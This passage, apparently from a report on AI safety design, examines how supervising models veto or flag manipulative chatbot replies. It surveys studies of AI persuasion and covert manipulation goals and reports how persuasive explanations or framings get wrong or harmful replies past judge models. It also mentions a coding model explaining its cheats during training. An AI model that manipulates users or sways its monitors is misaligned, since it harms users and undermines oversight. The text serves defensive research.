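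A supervising model can find the technique in the text, but not the impaired decision or the harm, which happen in the person's life. The words "reasonably likely" help a little because they allow a judgement before anyone is hurt. For example, a supervising model could reasonably treat guilt about taking medication as more dangerous than guilt about ending a chat. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and the assessment considers cumulative effects, the person's vulnerability and whether the harm is reversible. A single exchange rarely reveals any of these.

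The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* uses a manipulative chatbot as an example. The Commission expects the chatbot's provider to take proportionate measures before release, such as safe design, technical safeguards and user control. A veto could be one of those measures. The Commission also wants regulators to read the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the deception, but that it in principle excludes systems unlikely to cause significant harm. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur adds on its page *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

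A developer who vetoed only what Article 5 prohibits would therefore let a lot of petty manipulation through. Vetoing every manipulative cue would go well beyond the law, because under Recital 29 common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants to find out how strongly manipulative cues are correlated with effects on people. The studies, published in March 2026, covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India.

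Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on whether the police should use live facial recognition. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. In both versions of the chat, the model had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against the policy. It had instructions not to invent information or deceive in one version, and to use specific manipulative cues in the other.

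Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could give up part of a bonus payment for a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

A language model judge looked for eight cues in the public policy conversations:

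- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- doubt in the environment, which means undermining trust in the people and institutions around the user
- doubt in the user's own perception

It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The table gives the share of participants who showed each effect, calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards. "Grew firmer" covers people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement.

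| Effect | Cards | Covert goal only | Told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: grew firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: grew firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: grew firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

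In public policy, both chats changed more opinions and won more signatures than the cards did. The model used cues more than three times as often in one chat as in the other, but their effects did not differ significantly on any measure.

The drop from 30.3% to 8.8% of replies with cues roughly approximates a filter that removes about 70% of such replies without changing the generator's goal. With that filter, the share of people who changed sides would fall from 49% to 46%, still far above the 31% who did so after reading the cards. The true difference between the chats is uncertain, because with about 500 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from 3 points fewer to almost 10 points more people changing sides when the model was told to use cues.

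On the other two topics, finance and health, the instruction to manipulate made participants significantly more likely to become firmer in their views. On health, it also raised the share who changed sides from 41% to 55%. The researchers had validated their judge only on public policy, so they did not measure how often the cues appeared in these conversations. The instruction may also have worked through something other than the cues. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because its built-in safeguards made it stick to its script, but they rated its knowledge higher when it was told to manipulate (3.3 out of 5) than when it was not (2.8).

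Results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference. A developer who had found which cues influence British users would have to repeat the work for users in other countries.

None of these figures directly measures outcome harm. Deliberately harming participants would have been unethical, and participants who changed their opinions may have been responding to a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call their measure persuasive efficacy and use it as a stand-in for outcome harm.

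User ratings would not have revealed the manipulation either. On public policy, participants rated the chatbot's helpfulness at 4.24 out of 5 when it was told to use cues and 4.25 when it was not. They rated it slightly less balanced when it was told to use cues, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

### How reliable the cue judge was

The judge worked from a prompt with a few examples. To check it, Akbulut and colleagues collected 5,401 labels on 499 chatbot replies from 271 conversations, some of them synthetic. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge had 94.8% accuracy, 92.8% precision and 93.8% sensitivity.

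They also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, up to 100 for each cue. Two people labelled each reply. Against their labels, the updated judge had a precision of 69.9% and an accuracy of 57.3%, which is not much better than chance. The judge would do better on ordinary conversation, because this set contained no obviously clean replies, but a veto is most likely to be wrong on borderline replies like these.

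The human labels may be part of the problem. When experts labelled a small sample of the hard cases, their agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Akbulut and colleagues think this suggests that the judge's labels reflected a more stable idea of the cues than the lay annotators' labels did. They may be right, but 0.15 is still very low, and it is equally possible that nobody applied the definitions consistently.

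Even so, the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, because the judge was clearly responding to something in the text. In synthetic conversations, it found cues in 1.9% of replies when the model only helped a simulated user reach a decision, 22.3% when the model had a covert goal, and 64.5% when the model was also told to manipulate.

### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues then looked at whether conversations with a particular cue were more likely to change the participant's beliefs or actions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Othering and maligning, and casting doubt on the user's environment, were associated with more change in belief.

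Appeals to fear and guilt may put people off. The model may also have turned to them when a participant was already resisting, in which case they did not cause the resistance. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so they could not separate these explanations. They also tested many combinations without correcting for the number of tests, and errors by the judge would have obscured any real relationship. The directions are worth following up, but they are too uncertain to base a veto policy on.

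If these results hold up, a filter could veto many replies for fear and guilt alone, which were among the three most common cues along with othering, while removing the replies least likely to change anyone's mind. If the generator then used less guilt and cast more suspicion on the user's friends or newspapers, the number of detected cues might fall while its influence grew. Counting cues wouldn't reveal this, so a developer would have to test the filtered generator on people.

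A company still has good reason to veto appeals to guilt that don't work. It may decide that its chatbot shouldn't try to make people feel guilty, just as a shop may forbid its staff to bully customers whether or not it increases sales. This justifies the veto as a limit on process harm, but it doesn't entitle the company to claim that a 70% fall in cues has made its users safer by the same amount.

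### Persuasion by weight of facts

Much of the influence that remains without the cues probably comes from information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They gave the models eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appealing to the listener's moral values and simply being as persuasive as possible.

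Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to moral values did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation explained an estimated 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

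A reply that lists six statistics about housing costs contains no cues for a cue judge to detect. If the statistics are true and relevant, the reply is rational persuasion and should pass. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive set-ups they could identify, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

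The false claims don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information also didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found similar results with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced, including world-champion debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. When the researchers limited the model to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage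 over debaters coached to beat it disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This correlation and the experiment that limited a model's response speed and length both suggest that making more claims is more persuasive. However, group averages can't show much about any one conversation, and limiting speed and length changes more than a model's claims. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

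A developer could respond with a fact-checking veto. This is feasible, since in the 2025 experiments accuracy ratings from a language model with web search correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But if a reply contains four claims and each independently has a 62% chance of being accurate, only about 15% of replies are free of error. Blocking the rest would leave little conversation, so it would be better to send them back for correction. If accurate claims persuade as well as inaccurate ones, the corrected chatbot would mislead people less but influence them almost as much.

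Limiting the number of claims would reduce the influence. In the 2026 experiments, holding the model to human speed and length cut its effect by 4.2 percentage points, from around 14. But the same limit would apply to a doctor's chatbot explaining the evidence for a vaccine, or to a model giving a student the best case against their own essay at the student's request. The density of facts doesn't show whether they serve the reader, so a filter strict enough to stop this kind of persuasion would also stop legitimate argument.

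How much a developer needs to worry about this influence depends partly on how long it lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the models' average effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A single conversation about tax policy may therefore have little lasting effect. But even a temporary effect can matter if the person acts on it before it fades, or talks to the chatbot every day.

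### Warning the user instead of blocking

If neither the text nor the number of cues shows whether a reply will harm someone, a developer might prefer to warn the user and let them decide. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a separate model that follows a conversation and displays a cartoon dog beside it. The dog barks when the model detects one of five "dark patterns": flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in something the user did not ask for, and harmful advice. A short message names the suspected pattern and invites the user to think again. SHIELD also issues warnings, but its tests did not measure what people did after reading them.

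The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had scripted ten dark patterns into its 28 replies, each followed by a decision. In one case, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. There were five groups of 30. One had no help, two were briefed on dark patterns beforehand (one of them with a writing exercise), and two received warnings during the conversation, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer by typing a reply before continuing.

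| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing with a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% |

Only the group that saw dismissable warnings differed significantly from the group with no help. For example, 13% of people who saw these warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with half of those without help. People who were required to write a reply did not differ significantly from either group, but with 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

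Participants could also flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted patterns. The dismissable warnings did not increase flagging, and people who saw them did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. Their results on individual patterns fit this, since participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern but still went along with 73% of the suggestions that came with them. Flagging may have been low in the warning groups simply because people had little reason to report a message that had just triggered a warning.

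The study did not establish whether warnings also discourage people from following good advice, because it counted compliance only at decisions that followed a scripted dark pattern. The earlier experiment with private warnings in hiring and investment decisions found that the warnings misled some users of an honest chatbot. Participants also had nothing at stake in the Paris trip, so they may have accepted or dropped suggestions more readily than they would with their own money.

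The model that triggered the warnings was less accurate in the experiment than in the test used to select it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose Llama-3.3-70B from nine open models because it agreed with the script on 92% of 90 test replies. During the experiment, agreement fell to about 80%. In the group with dismissable warnings, it missed an average of 1.27 of the ten scripted patterns (a sensitivity of 87%) and raised 4.07 false alarms on the 18 neutral replies (a false-positive rate of 23%, up from 8% in the selection test). Some decline was likely because the model was picked as the best of nine on a small test. The script was imperfect, but two human coders each found a dark pattern in only 2% of the neutral replies they checked, so most of the false alarms were the model's mistakes.

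A chatbot that blocked more than a fifth of its harmless replies would be unusable, yet warnings with this error rate still helped people. Whether to warn or block depends on how likely the verdict is to be right and what each kind of mistake costs. For a flagged reply, the expected losses are

pass: p × H

warn: p × (1 − e) × H + (1 − p) × W

block: (1 − p) × B

where p is the probability that the reply really is manipulative, H is the harm it would do, e is the share of that harm a warning prevents, W is the cost of a needless warning and B is the cost of a false block. The formula for blocking assumes that it prevents all of the harm.

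In the experiment, dismissable warnings cut compliance by about a quarter, so e might be 0.25. Suppose a needless warning does 0.5 units of harm and a false block does 5. For manipulation that would do 10 units of harm, such as pushing someone into a bad loan, the developer should pass the reply if p is below 17%, warn the user if it is between 17% and 37.5%, and block the reply above that. For flattery that would do 2 units of harm, warning becomes worthwhile only above 50% and blocking above 75%. These harm values are invented, but in general, blocking becomes preferable to warning as the verdict becomes more confident or the harm more serious.

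As with SHIELD, precision would be much lower in ordinary use. It was 68% in the experiment, where more than a third of the replies contained a scripted dark pattern, but it would be about 4% if only 1% of replies were manipulative. That is too low to justify even a warning in either example. A user with an honest chatbot would see about six false alarms in every 28 replies, and people tend to start ignoring warnings that keep appearing. A product would therefore need a much lower false-positive rate than the prototype's, though not as low as blocking would require.

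Warnings are also easier to time than blocks, because a warning can come after the user has received the full reply, as long as it comes before they act. It does little for someone the message has already hurt, such as a lonely user whose companion chatbot has just told them that nobody else cares. A warning also can't replace a training veto, because it doesn't stop the generator from learning from the conversation.

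The warning itself influences users, even though it leaves the decision to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their system as a second layer of persuasion, and it changed people's choices without making them report any greater awareness of manipulation. A company could use the same mechanism to warn users about a competitor's hotel. The monitor also reads every message and could identify who is easiest to steer. In the experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot and less likely to report noticing manipulation. The researchers therefore want outsiders to audit such monitors and the software to run on the user's own device, which their prototype did not yet do.

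## Whether the supervising model can itself be persuaded

A supervising model can only judge a reply by reading it, so wording that persuades a user may also persuade the model to approve it. The user and the model may not be persuaded by the same things, however. An appeal to pity might have no effect on the model, while a tidy but false explanation might convince it to allow the reply.

Mathematics is a good place to test whether a supervising model can be persuaded, because a wrong solution stays wrong however it is presented. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six mathematics benchmarks, then added short persuasive passages without changing the mathematics. The passages used seven techniques, including flattery, claims of expert approval and appeals to the judge's own earlier decisions.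 Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

The largest rise in the main results was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. Where a technique worked, the average rise ranged from 0.9% for pity to 3.6% for appeals to consistency. Those averages exclude cases where persuasion lowered scores. With GPT-4o as the judge, scores fell in 28 of 42 combinations of technique and benchmark and rose in the other 14. A shift of a tenth of a point can change a veto decision only when a reply is already close to the threshold, but a generator in training can produce many such replies. Combining two techniques also raised one judge's scores by up to 10.6%.

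Larger models were not reliably harder to persuade. Llama 3.1 70B was persuaded more often than the 8B version. Hwang and colleagues also tested two prompt changes, though only with one mid-sized judge on one benchmark. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion attempts weakened some techniques but did little against others. Asking it to reason before scoring tended to make it easier to persuade, because its reasoning incorporated the persuasive claims.

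### Explanations that merely sound right

All of those judges are now old. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 others, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with the answer. The table gives the averages across the judges.

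| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications for wrong answers misled the judge as much as arguments built from a list of 41 persuasion techniques. How rhetorical an argument sounded was unrelated to how well it worked, so filtering out pushy language would not protect the judge. Generic filler did not help wrong answers get past the judge; the explanation had to support the particular answer.

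The judges also stopped rejecting so many correct answers, which is why their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory. In the terms of a veto, a judge's ability to tell wrong answers from correct ones is

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate)

and its reluctance to accept an answer is

c = ½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false-positive rate)]

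where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Putting the table's averages into these formulas, a plain justification moves d′ from 0.54 to 0.61, which is hardly a change, but moves c from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges could tell the answers apart about as well as before and had simply become easier to satisfy, as if someone had raised the threshold for a veto.

A developer could in principle measure the threshold on replies that come with explanations and lower it again. That works less well if the generator explains only its bad replies. Wong and colleagues' coding model moved in that direction during training, adding explanations to more of its cheats.

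The newest judges did somewhat better, but not consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, while GPT-5.4 rejected fewer. Luna was swayed on a second set of questions, however. Knowing the answer helped, but persuasive arguments still cut the judges' rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77% on easy questions, which they got right 93% of the time on their own.

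*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a reply sounds affects safety judges. The researchers added fixed text around 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals to change how they sounded, leaving the replies themselves untouched. Most of the eight judges' verdicts barely changed. With one framing, however, GPT-4o-mini passed 19.9% of the harmful replies it had previously caught, and with another, Llama Guard 4 passed 12.3%. The same framings changed the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and another guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, by less than half a percentage point.

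Llama Guard 4 repeated nearly all of its errors when asked again, so repeating the check would not have caught them. GPT-4o-mini's errors were concentrated in prose. The most effective framing got 46% of disinformation replies past it, but none of the 17 replies about hacking. This is discouraging for detecting manipulation, since manipulation is nearly always prose.

A supervising model may be even easier to sway when it compares two replies. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested whether apologies, citations and length affect language models that evaluate safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that apologetic wording and similar surface features could shift these models' preferences by as much as 98%.

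### Good arguments and good advocates

A supervising model that ignored every explanation would also be a bad judge, because some explanations are true. Courts have the same difficulty. Suttle and Lillis (2026) write in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so". A judge has to be open to argument to give the parties a hearing, but also has to decide the case rather than always side with the better advocate.

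They tested this on 15 appeals from the US, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so neither side was plainly right. Four language models wrote arguments as advocates, and 20 set-ups of other and overlapping models decided the cases after reading one argument from each side. Each advocate argued for either party at random. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each should therefore have won half the time. For any pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define

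persuadability = |first advocate's wins − second advocate's wins| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. Averaged over all pairs, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of trials on average. The best advocate beat the worst in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge.

A model can get a low score because it judges arguments poorly. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning appeared to be the most independent judge, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. It also abandoned its original view in 82% of trials after reading an argument for only the other side. It probably couldn't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision in only 11% of trials when the order changed, and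 in 7% to 11% after a one-sided argument.

It is less clear whether the judges were responding to law or to style. Advocates won slightly more often when they had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which suggests that content had some effect. Two law graduates also compared the advocates' work. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judges did, but neither gave the lowest rating to GPT-4o, which the judges consistently found least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other barely more than chance (kappa = 0.116), so their ratings are a weak standard for judging which influence was undue.

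A supervising model usually sees only one side of the argument, because the generator supplies both the reply and the reasons for it, and nobody argues for the user. Suppose a chatbot advises a user not to tell her brother about a loan, saying that he has taken money from her before. If the user said so earlier, the conversation supports the explanation and a veto would probably be a false block. If the claim appears only in the chatbot's explanation, it shouldn't count at all, yet it makes the advice sound just as sensible. The supervising model can safely use a justification only as a list of claims to check.

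How the justification is presented also affects whether a model changes its decision. With its larger reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it read the case and the opposing argument afresh, and in 55% when a user made the argument in reply to the model's own earlier decision. Other Claude models showed the same pattern, while GPT-5.1 showed the reverse. Letting a generator appeal against a veto in the same conversation would therefore recreate the condition in which at least some models are more easily persuaded, so a fresh copy of the supervising model should review the appeal.

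### Blind spots that run in families

The supervising model can approve the generator's mistakes without being persuaded if it is already inclined to accept them. The two models may have learned the same falsehoods from similar data, as the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns for medical text. Or the supervising model may favour writing that resembles its own.

The second effect is present in current models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared rankings of the same answer:

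bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

On average, the models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers were among the weakest. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

Judges also favor text from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared judges from four families of older open models, none of which judged its own text. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from judges in other families. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable to the judge per token, and accounting for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. The judges may therefore have favored text because it was familiar, though this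 kind of analysis can't prove it.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor responses from its own model family, is probably a smaller problem for a veto than for a ranking. A ranking requires a choice between answers that may all be acceptable, so it can reveal a preference too weak to change a verdict about harm. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked whether judges were less likely to fail responses from their own family and found no strong pattern.

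Shared errors are harder to avoid. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a leaderboard on which each question had three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. After controlling for accuracy, this figure was only about two percentage points higher for models from the same company, so using a competitor's model as the supervisor would have removed very little of the overlap.

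### Changing what the supervising model reads and answers

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models had become harder to oversee, so developers can't count on today's weaknesses in supervision going away. One simple remedy is to replace a general question about harm with fixed ones. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter prompt that told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content a reader could act on. The new prompt reduced the share of otherwise caught replies that got through under the most effective framing from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already warned about that framing, so narrowing the question helped more than the warning did.

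Stating the rules also helps reduce false blocks. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, 2026) found that telling a judge what requirements the text had to meet reduced its false alarms more than any other information supplied. In a separate test, making the judge cite a numbered sentence for each complaint reduced them a little further.

However, fixed questions don't remove the preference for familiar text. Ansari and colleagues found this preference with and without grading criteria, and they cite work by Pombal and colleagues that found it even with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A checklist also covers only the tactics its author thought of. "Could the user act on this?" is the wrong question for detecting manipulation, and nobody has shown that a prompt about guilt or isolation would bring the same tenfold improvement.

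Another option is to hide the generator's justification from the supervising model. Cai and colleagues found that judges caught more wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but also rejected nearly twice as many correct ones. A developer can't hide the explanation when it is part of the reply, because the supervising model must read whatever the user will read. Combining the answer and explanation into one response made the judges more lenient towards wrong answers.

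The supervising model should see the evidence even if it isn't shown the argument. Kumar and colleagues had three judges check claims against source documents. Without the source, the average of their sensitivity and specificity was between 0.57 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. With it, the range was 0.78 to 0.80. The most expensive judge cost more than ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge without the source scored well below the worst judge with it. On news summaries, however, showing a correct reference summary alongside the article undid most of the gain in precision from the article.

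A compromise is to have the supervising model judge the reply and the evidence first, then show it the justification and ask again. If its verdict changes, the reply would go to closer review. Cai and colleagues tested something similar by having judges answer the question themselves before they assessed the proposed answer. This increased the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 13% relative to judging with the explanation alone. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased it by 25%, but the effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 percentage points for one model to a loss of one point for another. Developers therefore have to test such instructions on the model that will use them.

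### Adding other supervisors

Several dissimilar supervising models should catch more harmful replies than one, but the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of harmful replies. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of harmful replies get past both. If the second model misses 60% of what the first missed, 12% get past both. Letting either model issue a veto can also nearly double the false blocks. Requiring both to agree reduces false blocks, but with the overlapping misses it also lowers the share of harmful replies blocked to 72%, compared with 80% for one model alone.

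Using a different type of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper type of judge, and found correlated errors across the two types and across vendors. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even with more effort. Some of these errors may not reflect a shared weakness, because the human raters sometimes disagreed and may have followed conventions that nobody had written down for the judges.

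A probe is a more promising partner for a text judge than a second language model, since Anthropic found that a probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of a language model. But a probe reads activations that the generator computes while processing the same conversation, so a persuasive justification might alter them too. Training can also shift these activations. The persuasion experiments described here tested only judges that read text or images.

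People have the advantage of not sharing a model's training data, and they can notice an absurd pattern that no prompt mentions, but presentation can still sway them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate between two language models about a detective story and name the culprit. When one side tried to gain an advantage through jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case, judgments moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Participants earned a bonus for the right answer, so they had a reason to be careful.

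The researchers kept only slanted debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one language model, so the figure doesn't measure how often such rhetoric works on people in general. But it shows that material that has already swayed a model can also sway human reviewers, and this is the material a developer would want them to check.

Human reviewers can also check only a small share of the replies. If 1% of the replies that passed were harmful, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 0.1%, the chance would be 26%, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the harmful reply. Reviewers can find more by starting with replies on which two supervising models disagreed, or on which a model changed its verdict when shown the justification. They also need to check some random replies, because the models won't disagree about a harmful reply that they all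 miss.
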